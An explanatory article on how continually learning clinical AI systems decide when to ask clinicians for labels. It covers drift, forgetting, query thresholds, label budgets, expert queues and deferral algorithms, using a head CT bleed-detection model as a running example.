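# Expert-label requests in continually learning clinical AI

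## What a label request policy decides

Clinical AI systems analyze medical data, such as scans or laboratory values, and return a finding or a risk estimate. Many receive no further training once a hospital starts using them. A continually learning system keeps training on new cases, which requires correct answers for at least some of them. Often only a clinician can supply those answers. In a label request, the system sends a clinician a question about a case and stores the answer as the correct output. The request policy sets which cases the system sends, how often it sends requests, how long it waits for an answer and what it does with the answer.

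A model that reads 400 head CT scans a day for bleeding inside the skull might request a radiologist's label for some of them. The share of scans it requests labels for is its query rate. At a 5% rate, it requests labels for 20 scans a day, which takes an hour of a radiologist's time at three minutes per label. At 20%, it takes four hours. Three minutes is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, but some labels take much longer. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025), in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, put the time to label a single image at anything from minutes to hours. If the model needed every bleed outlined, and that took half an hour per scan, the 5% rate would require ten hours a day.

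Oversight burden is the time and mental effort that label requests take from clinicians, and the interruptions they cause. It affects safety as well as staffing. If a hurried radiologist answers less accurately, the model stores the errors as correct labels and trains on them.

### Drift and forgetting

A model that worked well last year needs new labels because of drift, which is change over time in the patients, the equipment or the link between data and diagnosis. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sorts drift into three types, and all three could affect the CT model. A new scanner could change how the images look (covariate shift). A new trauma unit could raise the share of scans that show bleeding (label shift). Radiologists could also start to report tiny bleeds that they used to pass over, so the same image would have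 a different correct answer (concept drift).

Some drift has mundane causes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model with 48 inputs to predict hospital admissions. In March 2023 a laboratory kit changed, and the values of one blood test began to move away from their old range. The monitoring system detected the shift within months. The shift would have threatened the predictions only if that input had carried more weight. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a test in which performance did fall over time. The test used five models that predict death in hospital and 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland.

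Clalit's monitor needed no labels because it watched only the inputs. Such a monitor can detect a change in the inputs, but it cannot show whether the model is now wrong. Somebody has to read the scans to find that out. Monitoring accuracy alone can miss changes in the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, found that performance was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted.

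Training on the new cases, the obvious remedy, can make the model perform worse on earlier kinds of case. This loss is called forgetting, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes it as rapid and drastic. It happens because a neural network uses one set of weights for all cases. Training adjusts those weights to fit the current cases, and nothing in the basic procedure protects the fit to earlier ones. After a month of training on scans from a new machine, the CT model might read those scans well but start to miss bleeds on scans from the old machine, which is still in use.

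A rehearsal memory, a store of old labelled cases that the system mixes into later training, reduces the risk. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Active Learning Using Pseudo-Domains for Limited Labelling Resources*, tested one on a model that estimates a person's age from a brain MRI. The model trained first on images from one scanner, then on images from three others in turn, with labels for at most a tenth of the new cases. The memory held 128 images, divided evenly among groups of similar-looking images. Average error on the first scanner was 6.44 years before the new scanners were introduced and 6.40 years afterwards. With a simpler scheme that labelled every tenth case and did not balance its memory, the error rose to 11.91 years.

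Forgetting does not always occur. In the same paper's heart segmentation task, even the simple scheme performed about as well on the first scanner at the end as it had at the start. A larger memory is not always better either. In that task, memories of 128 images or more slowed adaptation to the newest scanner.

### Choosing from a pool and choosing in a stream

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the system chooses which cases to have labelled. Most of the research concerns a stored pool of unlabelled cases. The system ranks every case in the pool, sends the top few to an expert, retrains and ranks again.

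In a working hospital, cases arrive in a stream, and the system must decide whether to request a label for each one before it sees the next. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, compare this to the secretary problem, in which a manager must accept or reject each applicant before meeting the next. If the day's 400 scans were collected in a pool, the CT model could rank them at midnight and send out the 20 most useful. In a stream, it has to judge at nine in the morning whether a scan will be among the day's top 20.

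A middle option is to collect a small batch of cases and choose among them. *Improving Clinical Target Volume Segmentation Accuracy using Anatomical Priors and Active Learning* (2026) replayed radiotherapy trial cases in groups of ten. In each of four rounds, it selected cases where the model had low confidence or where its outline overlapped poorly with the expert's, then updated the model. The overlap rule worked only because oncologists had already reviewed every case. A live system has no expert outline to compare with before it requests one, so it could use only the confidence rule.

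Little of this has reached the market. Luo and colleagues knew of "no or few" radiology products that explicitly aim to use active learning.

### Protecting this patient and teaching the model

The model can still learn from a label requested at midnight, but that label comes too late to help a patient who came in at nine. Deferral means handing the decision on the present patient to a clinician, whether or not the model learns from it. The CT model can defer a scan without storing anything. It can also request a label for a scan from last week, which can help only future patients because that patient has already been treated.

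Asking an expert about a case can both settle it and give the system a labelled example to store. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2025) study a system that can either ask the expert, with both of these effects, or guess. When it guesses, it learns nothing, not even whether it was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue of questions for the expert, so asking also delays the questions behind it.

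The cases a model should defer to an expert are not always the ones it would learn most from. If a patient moved during a scan and the image is badly blurred, the model may well be wrong, so a radiologist should look. But the model would learn little from the radiologist's label, since the next blurred scan will be just as hard to read. When a routine scan arrives from a machine installed that morning, the model is probably right about it, but a label could improve its reading of thousands of later scans.

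Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. To avoid errors on the cases it keeps, a system should hand over those with the highest expected error, but to learn, it should request the labels that would most reduce error across all future cases after retraining. In a small artificial problem where they could compute both quantities exactly, they used each rule to select a fifth of the inputs. The two selections were largely different, and the rule for avoiding errors selected inputs in the noisy region.

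A policy that uses one score and one threshold therefore compromises between the two aims, whether or not anyone intended it. In a hospital, the patient's needs have to come first, so on a day with many deferrals, they may use up the expert's whole hour, leaving no time for the scans the model would learn most from.

### The four choices

A policy has to settle four things: the trigger, the query rate, the deadline and the update.

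The trigger is the condition that causes a request, usually an uncertainty score above some threshold. The score is meant to be high when the model's output is likely to be wrong. Not all products supply one. A Siemens program for finding bleeds on head CT reports only "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed", but the prototype in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* adds a confidence score. A hospital can also compute a score without access to the model's inner workings. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran a separate group of models beside a haemorrhage detector and used the group to grade confidence in each of the detector's predictions on 2,919 studies.

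The query rate depends on the threshold and on that day's cases, so most policies also need a label budget, which caps requests over a period. The deadline sets how long a request stays open and what happens when it lapses. Cacciarelli and Kulahci list what to query, when to query and when to update among the main questions for learning on streams, but not how long to wait for a reply. This omission matters in a clinic because the label delay (the time from request to answer) depends on how busy people are, and unanswered requests form a backlog.

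The update rule determines how experts' answers change the model. *Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty score to decide when a kidney pathology model should retrain on new images, and limits how far retraining may lower any performance measure. Luo and colleagues advise against letting new labels change the running system directly. They would collect labels for a later version, released after regulatory approval, so a label may not help anyone for months.

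This example uses invented settings to follow one scan through such a policy. At 10:40 a scan arrives from a patient who fell at home. A thin bright line along the inside of the skull could be blood or an artefact from the bone. The model puts the probability of bleeding at 0.55. The trigger fires for any probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the system has used only 11 of the day's 20 requests, so it sends the question to a radiologist with a deadline of 30 minutes. At 11:02 the radiologist answers that it is blood. The patient goes for treatment, and the system stores the label. On Sunday the system trains a new version of the model on the week's labels mixed with old cases from the memory. It tests the new version on a fixed set of scans and keeps that version only if it passes.

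If no answer had come by 11:10, the policy would have needed a fallback. It could drop the label, but it would still have to send the scan to someone else because the patient needs care. If the system drops labels whenever the department is busy, its training set will tend to have too few of the cases that come in during busy hours.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

That 0.55 could have two different causes. The model may have seen few scans with this artefact, in which case fifty more labels would resolve the uncertainty. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Or the image may not contain enough information to tell blood from bone, so that even a perfect reader of CT would have to guess. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels will not remove, though a different measurement might. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labelled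 cases when epistemic uncertainty dominates and taking further measurements of each case when aleatoric uncertainty does. For this patient, the further measurement might be an MRI.

The evidence is mixed for aiming label requests at the reducible part of uncertainty, though this seems the logical choice. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, made synthetic images for which they could compute both the reducible and irreducible parts exactly. They found that choosing cases by the reducible part made better use of labels than choosing by standard scores. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, had to estimate the two parts, as any hospital would. On two tabular datasets, choosing by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing by the reducible part, and most of the elaborate methods did no better than a plain network trained on randomly chosen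 cases.

Hofman and colleagues suggest that poor estimates may be the cause, but they cannot be the full explanation. Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled, which let them calculate the model's reducible error on each one, and choosing labels by standard scores still generally worked better than choosing them by reducible error. This conflicts with the synthetic result, and the images with many labellers seem closer to head CT, where readers also disagree. High reducible error on one odd scan is a weak reason to request a label if few future scans resemble it.

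The distinction still matters for workload. Hofman and colleagues tracked reducible and irreducible uncertainty through a data stream whose inputs changed abruptly. The reducible part spiked, then fell as the model learned, but the irreducible part stayed high and kept the total high. A trigger set on total uncertainty would therefore keep requesting labels after the model had stopped learning from them.

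### What a threshold means

A threshold also depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the scans it gives a 0.8 probability of bleeding do show bleeding. Developers often improve calibration by fitting a correction to the model's raw probabilities. But a calibrated score can still be useless for choosing cases. If a tenth of all scans show bleeding and the model gives every scan a probability of 0.1, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no basis for choosing which scans to label. A score can also rank scans well while its values are far off. That error doesn't matter if the policy takes the 20 highest-scoring scans from a pool, but it matters a good deal if the policy applies a fixed threshold to a stream.

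Drift makes this worse because it can change the scale of the score, as Cacciarelli and Kulahci point out. A threshold that gave a 5% query rate in January might give 20% after a scanner upgrade. The same threshold would then require four hours of the radiologist's time instead of one.

Checking calibration also requires labels, and the system has them only for the cases it asked about. Saketos and colleagues describe how, once the estimate for some confidence level becomes too optimistic, the system stops requesting labels at that level and so doesn't get the ones that would have corrected the estimate. One way to get those labels is an audit sample of cases chosen for review at random with known probability.

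Several kinds of evidence bear on these choices. Mathematical theory can prove how few questions suffice, but only under its assumptions, and both Réveillard and colleagues and Saketos and colleagues assume an expert who is never wrong. Tests on recorded patient data compare policies on identical cases, but the labels are already on file, so these tests don't capture delay or expert fatigue. Systems in hospital use show whether clinicians answer at all during ordinary work. Hospital records of workload and response times give realistic figures for delay, but mostly don't show whether the answers were right. Finding that out requires experiments on clinicians, which can vary the workload and measure the errors. Simulations can combine these findings to estimate how overload would affect the model, though the estimates are only as good as the numbers used.

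## The theory of when a label is worth its cost

Suppose the radiologist answers every label request at once and is always right. A request then removes the risk of error for this patient, and it is worth sending when

(chance of error × cost of an error) + value of the label for later cases > cost of the request.

Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 100 to an error and 5 to a label request, in any unit it chooses. If the label has no later value, the system should request it when the chance of error is above 5%, because the expected loss from an error is then more than 5. If the label is also worth 3 to later cases, the expected loss for this patient needs to exceed only 2, so the threshold falls to 2%. If the label is worth more than 5 to later cases, a request is justified even on a scan that the model is certain to get right.

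### What a label is worth to later cases

The later value is the hardest term to estimate, since it depends on how much the model still has to learn and how many cases are still to come. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, studied it in a simple setting where a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a query carries a fixed fraction of that. Their model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs. The sign of the total, called the margin, determines its answer. A margin near zero means the case lies close to the boundary between the two answers.

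They first derived the myopic rule, which minimises the cost of the present case and ignores all later ones. It queries cases whose margin is below a threshold that shrinks over time. This rule fails when queries are expensive. An untrained model that guesses between two answers is wrong half the time. If a query costs more than half as much as a mistake, guessing always has the lower expected cost for the present case, so the system never queries and never learns.

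For cheaper queries, Cui and colleagues also searched numerically for the schedule with the lowest total cost over the whole stream. The schedules they found queried more early on than the myopic rule did and cost less overall, and the advantage grew with the cost of a query. The 3 in the example above should therefore change over time. It might be 4 in the week after installation and close to 0 shortly before the hospital retires the model.

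The best cases to query also depended on the aim. To minimize total cost, the system should query the cases with the smallest margins, which are those nearest the decision boundary. To minimize error at the end of the stream with a fixed number of labels, the best schedules queried cases at intermediate distances and skipped the nearest and farthest. Every case in this setting has a clear right answer, so noise such as blurred scans is not the only reason protecting the current patient and teaching the model require different labels.

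### Asking at random

With a fixed threshold, a model that is confidently wrong about some kind of case never requests a label for it. *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006) replaces the threshold with a probability. The system queries a case with margin m with probability b/(b+|m|), where b is a positive constant and a larger b makes queries more likely. This probability falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. With b = 1, the system queries every case with a margin of 0, half of those with a margin of 1 and a tenth of those with a margin of 9.

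They applied this to the perceptron, a linear classifier that changes its weights only when a label shows that it was wrong, and proved a limit on the expected number of mistakes, including those on cases the system never queried. Suppose some fixed linear rule gets every case right with a margin of at least 0.1, when its weights and all the inputs are scaled to length 1. With b = 0.5, the perceptron then makes at most 100 mistakes on average, regardless of the number of cases or their order. A perceptron that receives every label has the same limit.

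The proof works because the query probability cancels the effect of the margin. In this example, the mistakes that the system observes draw on a fixed allowance of 50. A mistake at margin m uses b+|m| of the allowance if the system observes it, which happens with probability b/(b+|m|). Each mistake therefore uses b, or 0.5, on average, whether the model was hesitant or confident, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 100. If no linear rule fits all the cases, this limit rises as the fit of the best one worsens.

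This guarantee covers mistakes but not the number of label requests, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left an upper limit on requests as an open problem. In their test on 40,000 Reuters news stories, they tuned several versions of their algorithm to the same accuracy. The basic version requested about 60% of the labels, while a variant that also used correlations between inputs requested about 9%. At those rates, a department with 400 scans a day would get 240 requests or 36, and the theory does not predict which rate a hospital would see.

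### Regret and label complexity

Regret is how much worse a system does than a reference that already knows what the system has to learn. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the reference is the best possible classifier, and regret is the number of extra mistakes the learner makes. If that classifier would make 300 mistakes on 10,000 scans and the learner makes 380, the learner's regret is 80. Label complexity is the number of labels a method needs to reach a given accuracy. For a stream, the related measure is how the number of queries grows with the number of cases, usually written T.

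At best, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, T. A system that needed 50 × ln T labels would send 345 requests in the first 1,000 cases, 460 in the first 10,000 and 576 in the first 100,000. A system with a fixed query rate of 5% would send 50, 500 and 5,000, so it would request fewer labels at first but far more later.

Such slow growth requires favourable data. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves it for cases where some model available to the learner gets every answer right. *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* (Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, 2011) allows noisy labels but requires the probability of each answer to stay at least a fixed distance from one half. Outside such low-noise conditions, according to *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), theory offers few general guarantees.

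Head CT doesn't meet the coin-toss condition, because some images don't contain enough information to tell blood from bone. Sekhari and colleagues proved limits on regret and queries that both include the number of cases on which even the best classifier is nearly undecided. If 2% of scans are like that, there are 200 in the first 10,000 and 2,000 in the first 100,000, so the limit on queries grows in proportion to the number of scans.

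Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, let the learner decline to predict on uncertain cases for a fixed penalty. The learner then needs exponentially fewer training labels, even without a low-noise condition. But when a clinical system declines to predict, a radiologist still has to read the scan, so the 2% remains on the worklist.

### When a wrong guess goes unseen

If the CT model clears a scan that contains a small bleed and nobody checks, the system receives no sign of its mistake. Réveillard and colleagues study this problem in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*. In their setup, d numbers describe each case, and there are N possible answers. In their tests, a correct guess scored 1, a call to the expert scored −1 and a wrong guess scored −10. With those scores, and ignoring what the system might learn from the label, calling the expert is better than guessing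 when the chance of error exceeds 2 in 11, or about 18%. Regret is measured against a reference that knows every answer without calling the expert, so it includes the penalty for calls as well as mistakes.

Their most cautious algorithm, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier, assumes that the cases with a given label fill a convex region, one with no dents or gaps. When a single number describes each case, that region is an interval. Suppose an expert has labelled potassium readings of 3.7 and 4.9 as normal. The algorithm then labels 4.2 as normal by itself, because 4.2 lies between those two readings, but refers 5.1 to the expert. Its labels are always correct as long as the regions are convex and the expert is right.

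Calls become rare because a new reading is less and less likely to be the highest or lowest seen for its answer. Once an answer has come up 100 times, the chance that the latest reading was one of these extremes is 2 in 100. Adding up these chances over the stream shows that the expected number of calls grows logarithmically with the number of cases. For one number per case and two possible answers, Réveillard and colleagues proved a bound that gives at most 37 calls on average in 10,000 cases. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate of growth by more than a constant factor.

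The bound on regret grows as (log T)^d, where d is the number of values describing each case. The number of cases the expert must label before the known regions cover much of the space grows exponentially with d. The text data in the tests had between 784 and 4,096 values per case, and no hospital will see enough patients for the cautious algorithm to work at that size.

For shorter streams, they propose the Center-based Classifier. It calls the expert on every case until it has a good estimate of the typical case for each answer. It then matches each new case to the nearest typical one and never calls the expert again. If the groups are well separated and equally common, its regret is proportional to N log N and does not depend on the length of the stream. The bound is looser when some diagnoses are rare, because its main term is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest answer.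 A finding that occurs once in 1,000 scans makes that term 20 times larger than one that occurs once in 50.

The third algorithm is a compromise that guesses an answer when a case is much nearer to the labelled cases for that answer than to those for any other. It had the lowest regret of four methods on a set of Quora questions with 1,103 answer groups. But it has no proven regret bound, and Réveillard and colleagues reported its result at the threshold that performed best in the test, whereas a hospital would have to set the threshold before it knew the results.

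### Noisy measurements and very small budgets

So far, one label has been enough to settle a case. A noisy label, such as the result of an expensive test for disease risk, settles much less. *Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2023) studies a stream of patients who belong to a limited number of types. The system predicts the average result for each patient's type, and the total loss is the sum of the sizes of all prediction errors plus a cost B for each label.

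Their rule requests a label when the uncertainty about a type's average exceeds the cube root of B/M, where M is the number of patients of that type so far. If B is 1, the threshold is 0.5 at the eighth patient and 0.1 at the thousandth. The rule estimates common types more precisely because an error about a type recurs with every patient of that type. In the worst case, the total loss grows as the 2/3 power of the stream's length T, so a stream eight times as long has four times the loss. No rule can improve on this worst-case growth by more than logarithmic factors. The loss grows faster than logarithmically because halving the uncertainty of an average takes four times as many measurements.

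In a medical test, the rule's average loss was about 27% below that of the next-best method. The guarantee weakens quickly when continuous features replace the patient types. For one standard class of smooth functions, ten features raise the exponent from 2/3 to 12/13, so a longer stream of patients barely reduces the average loss per patient.

This approach assigns a cost to each label but doesn't limit the number of labels. In *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors*, Goebel, Solow and colleagues (2025) considered limits of two to ten labels in total. Their example is a vineyard that can afford only a few laboratory measurements of frost tolerance each winter. The standard method divides the stream into equal segments and requests one label in each. With four labels for 400 cases, the system would observe about the first 37 cases of each hundred without requesting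 a label. It would then request one for the first case with a higher uncertainty score than any of those, or for the last case of the hundred if none scored higher.

Goebel and colleagues improved on this in two ways. First, the system uses records of earlier seasons, which need no labels, to estimate how high the scores usually go and decide whether to wait. Second, it uses the few labels to weight existing predictors, which takes far less data than training a new one. On simulated crops and real grape measurements, this outperformed both evenly spaced queries and methods that ignored past seasons. A hospital could use last winter's unlabelled scans in the same way. However, the method selects labels only for learning, so it does not help a patient whose doubtful scan arrives after the system has used that segment's label.

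### How the assumptions fare in a hospital

The results of Réveillard and colleagues require cases to arrive independently of one another. Otherwise, an opponent could keep choosing cases midway between the closest known examples of two answers, and the system would have to call the expert almost every time or accept a steady chance of error. Hospitals face no such opponent, but their cases are not always independent, because patients return for repeat scans and outbreaks bring runs of similar cases. The results of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and of Cai and Kandasamy hold for any order of arrival, so they are safer guides here.

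A guarantee that holds for any order of arrival covers a change in the mix of patients, but not concept drift, where the correct label for the same kind of scan changes. If radiologists begin to report tiny bleeds, the hull-based system still holds the old "no bleed" labels, so it will keep guessing the old answer without asking an expert or getting feedback. The Center-based Classifier is worse off because it has stopped asking altogether. *Selective Sampling with Drift* (2014) extends the randomised rule to a target that moves over time and proves limits on its mistakes, but leaves the trade-off between queries and mistakes unclear. A hospital should therefore not let its label budget shrink just because label requests grow logarithmically, since labels become valuable again after a change.

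If the cost of an error is known, and the later value of the label is ignored, the system should ask when the probability of error exceeds the cost of a request divided by the cost of an error. Suppose a request costs 5. If a missed bleed costs 100, the threshold is 5%, and if it costs 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.5%. If a false alarm costs only 20, the threshold for that error is 25%. The system should therefore ask far more readily when it is about to clear a scan than when it is about to flag one. The cost of a request also varies, since an interruption is more disruptive on a busy shift.

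A hospital that cannot quantify the harm of an error can cap the error rate instead. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) presents a screening method that, with high probability, keeps the share of wrong diagnoses below a chosen level throughout the stream. The method assumes that risk follows a logistic curve. Compared with a policy that knows the true risks, the number of extra tests it uses grows only as the square root of the number of patients, T, ignoring logarithmic factors. But even that policy tests a fixed share of patients, so the total number of tests still grows in proportion to T. That share approaches 100% as the cap approaches zero.

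The cap also implies how many tests it is worth doing to prevent one error. The informed policy tests everyone whose chance of misdiagnosis exceeds some cutoff, and a cutoff of 5% means that preventing an error is worth 20 tests. The cap treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

The theory assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert is wrong 2% of the time, asking reduces the risk of error by two percentage points less than it would with a perfect expert. In the opening example, the threshold for asking rises from 5% to 7%, or from 2% to 4% when the label has later value. That later value also falls, because some of the labels are wrong. The hull-based system is especially vulnerable to wrong labels. One mistaken "normal" at a potassium of 6.0 would make it label every reading from 4.9 to 6.0 as normal from then on, without asking the expert again.

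Sekhari and colleagues allow for a noisy expert, but they assume that the expert's errors are random departures from a rule the system tries to match. If every radiologist in a department shared the same bad habit, the system would learn it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers experts who come and go with their shifts and grow less accurate as they tire. Its algorithm learns whom to ask, with regret that grows as T^(2/3), but it has to find out after each consultation whether that expert was right.

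### Correcting the expert's answer

An expert whose errors are predictable can still be worth asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A clinical equivalent would be a radiologist who consistently measures bleeds as 10% larger than they are. The paper's system learns a correction for each expert from the gap between that expert's answer and its own prediction. It sets the correction before it asks, then applies it to the answer.

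Early corrections are poor, which makes a useful expert look like a waste of money. If the system stops asking, it stops collecting the answers that would have improved the correction. The algorithm therefore favours experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of T, measured against a reference that uses the best correction and the best expert for each case from the start.

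On four data streams, the method's total cost was 2% to 7% below that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers uncorrected. Most of the gain probably came from the correction itself, since a standard selection rule with the same correction did equally well on three of the four streams. The streams were synthetic data and weather records, and the experts were simulated sensors and other forecasting models. The result therefore shows that the mathematics works, but not that clinicians' errors are regular enough to correct.

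Two of Montreuil and colleagues' assumptions are hard to meet on a ward. The first is that the system learns the true outcome after every case, whether or not it asked for a label. For a head CT, the radiologist's reading is often the only record of the true outcome, so there is nothing to check it against. A later biopsy or operation could show the true diagnosis for some patients, but they would not be a representative group. The second assumption is that asking does not change the outcome, just as a forecast does not change the weather. If a clinician predicts that a patient will deteriorate and starts treatment, the patient may stay well, and the system would then record a sound prediction as an error.

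## The theory of slow answers and busy experts

Most theory of label requests assumes that the expert answers at once. A radiologist with other work cannot do that, and every new request also delays the ones behind it. Suppose one clinician can answer 12 requests an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from request to answer, in hours, is

mean wait = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where both rates are per hour.

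| Requests per hour | Mean wait | Average backlog | Share that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | 37% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 11 | 61% |

The average backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean wait, which includes the time spent answering (Little's law). Going from 10 requests an hour to 11 yields one more label an hour but doubles the mean wait. At 12 an hour the backlog grows without limit, even for a clinician who can answer 12 an hour on average, because time spent idle when the queue is empty cannot be used to answer later requests.

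The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one clinician answers them in order and does nothing else, and that no request lapses. It also assumes that answer times follow an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few long ones. If every answer took exactly five minutes, the mean wait at 11 requests an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. Bursts of requests lengthen the wait, as do interruptions that call the clinician away. A hospital can use its records of response times to find out which of these matters most.

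### Two deadlines

A label request has two deadlines. The patient's deadline is the last time an answer can change that patient's care, and the training deadline is the last time it can enter the model's next update. For a suspected bleed, the patient's deadline might be in 30 minutes and the training deadline on Sunday night, so an answer after two hours would be too late to help the patient but could still be used in the update. For an outpatient scan sent on Saturday evening, the training deadline could come first. An answer on Monday would miss the update but arrive before the patient's appointment on Wednesday.

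A system therefore shouldn't cancel a request just because the patient's deadline has passed. It should move the request behind those that can still help a patient, because answering it first would take expert time that another patient needs.

When the patient's deadline passes without an answer, the system can act on its own output, hold the case or escalate it. Acting on its own output takes no staff time, but the system requested a label because that output was doubtful, so it is most likely to be wrong in these cases. A hospital can limit the harm by choosing the safer error, which for head CT usually means flagging the scan as a possible bleed. Holding the case delays the decision, which may be acceptable for a stable outpatient but not for someone who fell an hour ago. Escalation sends the case to another clinician, such as the consultant on call. It has to start before the deadline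 to leave time for the second reading, and it adds work to another queue that is probably busy at the same hours.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Saketos and colleagues include the expert queue in the decision about whether to defer a question. In their setup, a language model receives a stream of questions, at most one per round. For each question, the system either returns the model's answer or defers the question to a group of experts. The system always holds a deferred question until an expert answers it.

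When a question arrives, the state is the number of questions already waiting and the language model's confidence in its answer. There are separate penalties for each wrong answer returned, each deferral, and each round that a question spends waiting. The last of these, the holding cost, keeps adding up for questions left at the end until the experts have cleared them.

Deferring a question costs the review itself plus the extra waiting that the question adds to the queue, now and later. Call this total M, the marginal cost of deferral, and let c be the cost of an error. As with immediate answers, the best policy defers when the chance of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If accuracy is the chance that an answer at this confidence level is right, that means when

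accuracy < 1 − M/c.

Here, however, M rises with the backlog. Suppose c is 1, and M is 0.1 when the queue is empty and 0.3 when several questions are waiting. The threshold then falls from 90% to 70% as the queue fills. The system sends an answer with an 80% chance of being right to an expert in a quiet hour but returns it unchecked in a busy one.

The tests by Saketos and colleagues used penalties of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 per round of waiting, with experts who finished a question in 35% of rounds. With these settings, M is never below 0.306, so the best policy never defers an answer that is more than 69% likely to be right. When three questions are already waiting, M in the final round is 0.56, so the threshold falls to 44%.

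When experts answer more slowly, the queue stays short because the system lets more errors through. In a simulation with artificial data, Saketos and colleagues slowed the experts from answering one question every round to one every five rounds on average. The average queue stayed below one question throughout, but the share of correct answers fell from 99% to 77%, a drop that a hospital monitoring only its backlog would have missed.

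The holding cost is also a poor stand-in for a patient's deadline, because it is the same for every question and every round of waiting. A delay that hardly matters to an outpatient could be fatal to someone with a bleed. And the policy does not choose which waiting question the experts answer first.

### Learning when to trust the model

To use the threshold, the system must learn from the experts' answers how accurate the language model is at each confidence level. In the tests, the language model answered each question 20 times. The system took the most common answer and used the share of answers that agreed with it as the confidence, which gave 21 levels including zero.

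The algorithm, KL-PBD, starts by assuming that accuracy is zero at every level, so it defers readily. As reviews come back, it counts for each level how many there have been and how often the model was right. From these counts it works out the lowest accuracy q that is still compatible with the record, meaning the lowest q for which

n × KL(observed accuracy, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T.

Here n is the number of completed reviews at that level, T is the length of the stream, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. The algorithm then calculates M backwards from the last round and applies the threshold rule as if these pessimistic accuracies were true.

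For a stream of 100,000 questions, 80 correct answers in 100 reviews give a lower bound on accuracy of 55%, and 800 in 1,000 give 73%. If the threshold is 65%, the algorithm still defers at that level after 100 reviews but stops by 1,000.

Plugging the observed accuracy straight into the rule leads to the problem described earlier, in which an over-optimistic estimate cuts off the labels that would correct it. If the true accuracy at some level is 60%, so that the system should defer, there is a 60% chance that the first answer reviewed will be correct. That puts the estimate at 100%, which can be enough to stop the system from asking for more labels. An estimate that is too low does get corrected, because the system keeps asking, so the errors that last are overestimates, which are the dangerous ones. In 100 runs of one mathematics test, the regret of this plug-in method ranged from 11 to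 10,658 depending on chance.

This regret compares KL-PBD with a policy that knows the accuracy at every confidence level and faces the same queue. If each accuracy is at least γ away from any threshold it doesn't exactly equal, KL-PBD's regret grows at most in proportion to K × log T / γ, where K is the number of confidence levels. Without that condition, it grows roughly as the square root of K × T, so a stream four times as long at most about doubles the regret. Saketos and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can improve much on either rate.

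They also tested it on MedMCQA, 187,005 multiple-choice questions drawn mainly from medical exams, with the small language model Qwen3-4B. The model's confidence was almost useless as a guide to its accuracy, which barely varied across the levels below full agreement and was only 79% even when all 20 answers agreed. Over 100,000 questions, KL-PBD had a regret of 100, equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers. The plug-in method had a regret of 2,237, and a method that took the stated confidence at face value had 2,579. A cautious learner that ignored the queue did worst, at 7,611, but most of its disadvantage disappeared when Saketos and colleagues let the experts answer every question immediately.

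Two assumptions limit what this means for a continually learning system: the experts are always right, and the language model stays fixed. The system uses the experts' labels to learn when to trust the model, but never to improve the model itself. Retraining the model would change its accuracy at each confidence level, and the old reviews would describe a version no longer in use. Starting the counts again after each update would be slow, since collecting 100 reviews for each of 21 levels would take 15 weeks at 20 requests a day.

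### A classifier that learns from late reviews

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a classifier that does learn. A social media platform uses the system's output to keep or remove each post as soon as it arrives, and that decision stands until a human reviewer reverses it. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody views it. This lifetime corresponds to the patient's deadline, because a later review cannot undo any harm, although its label still improves the classifier.

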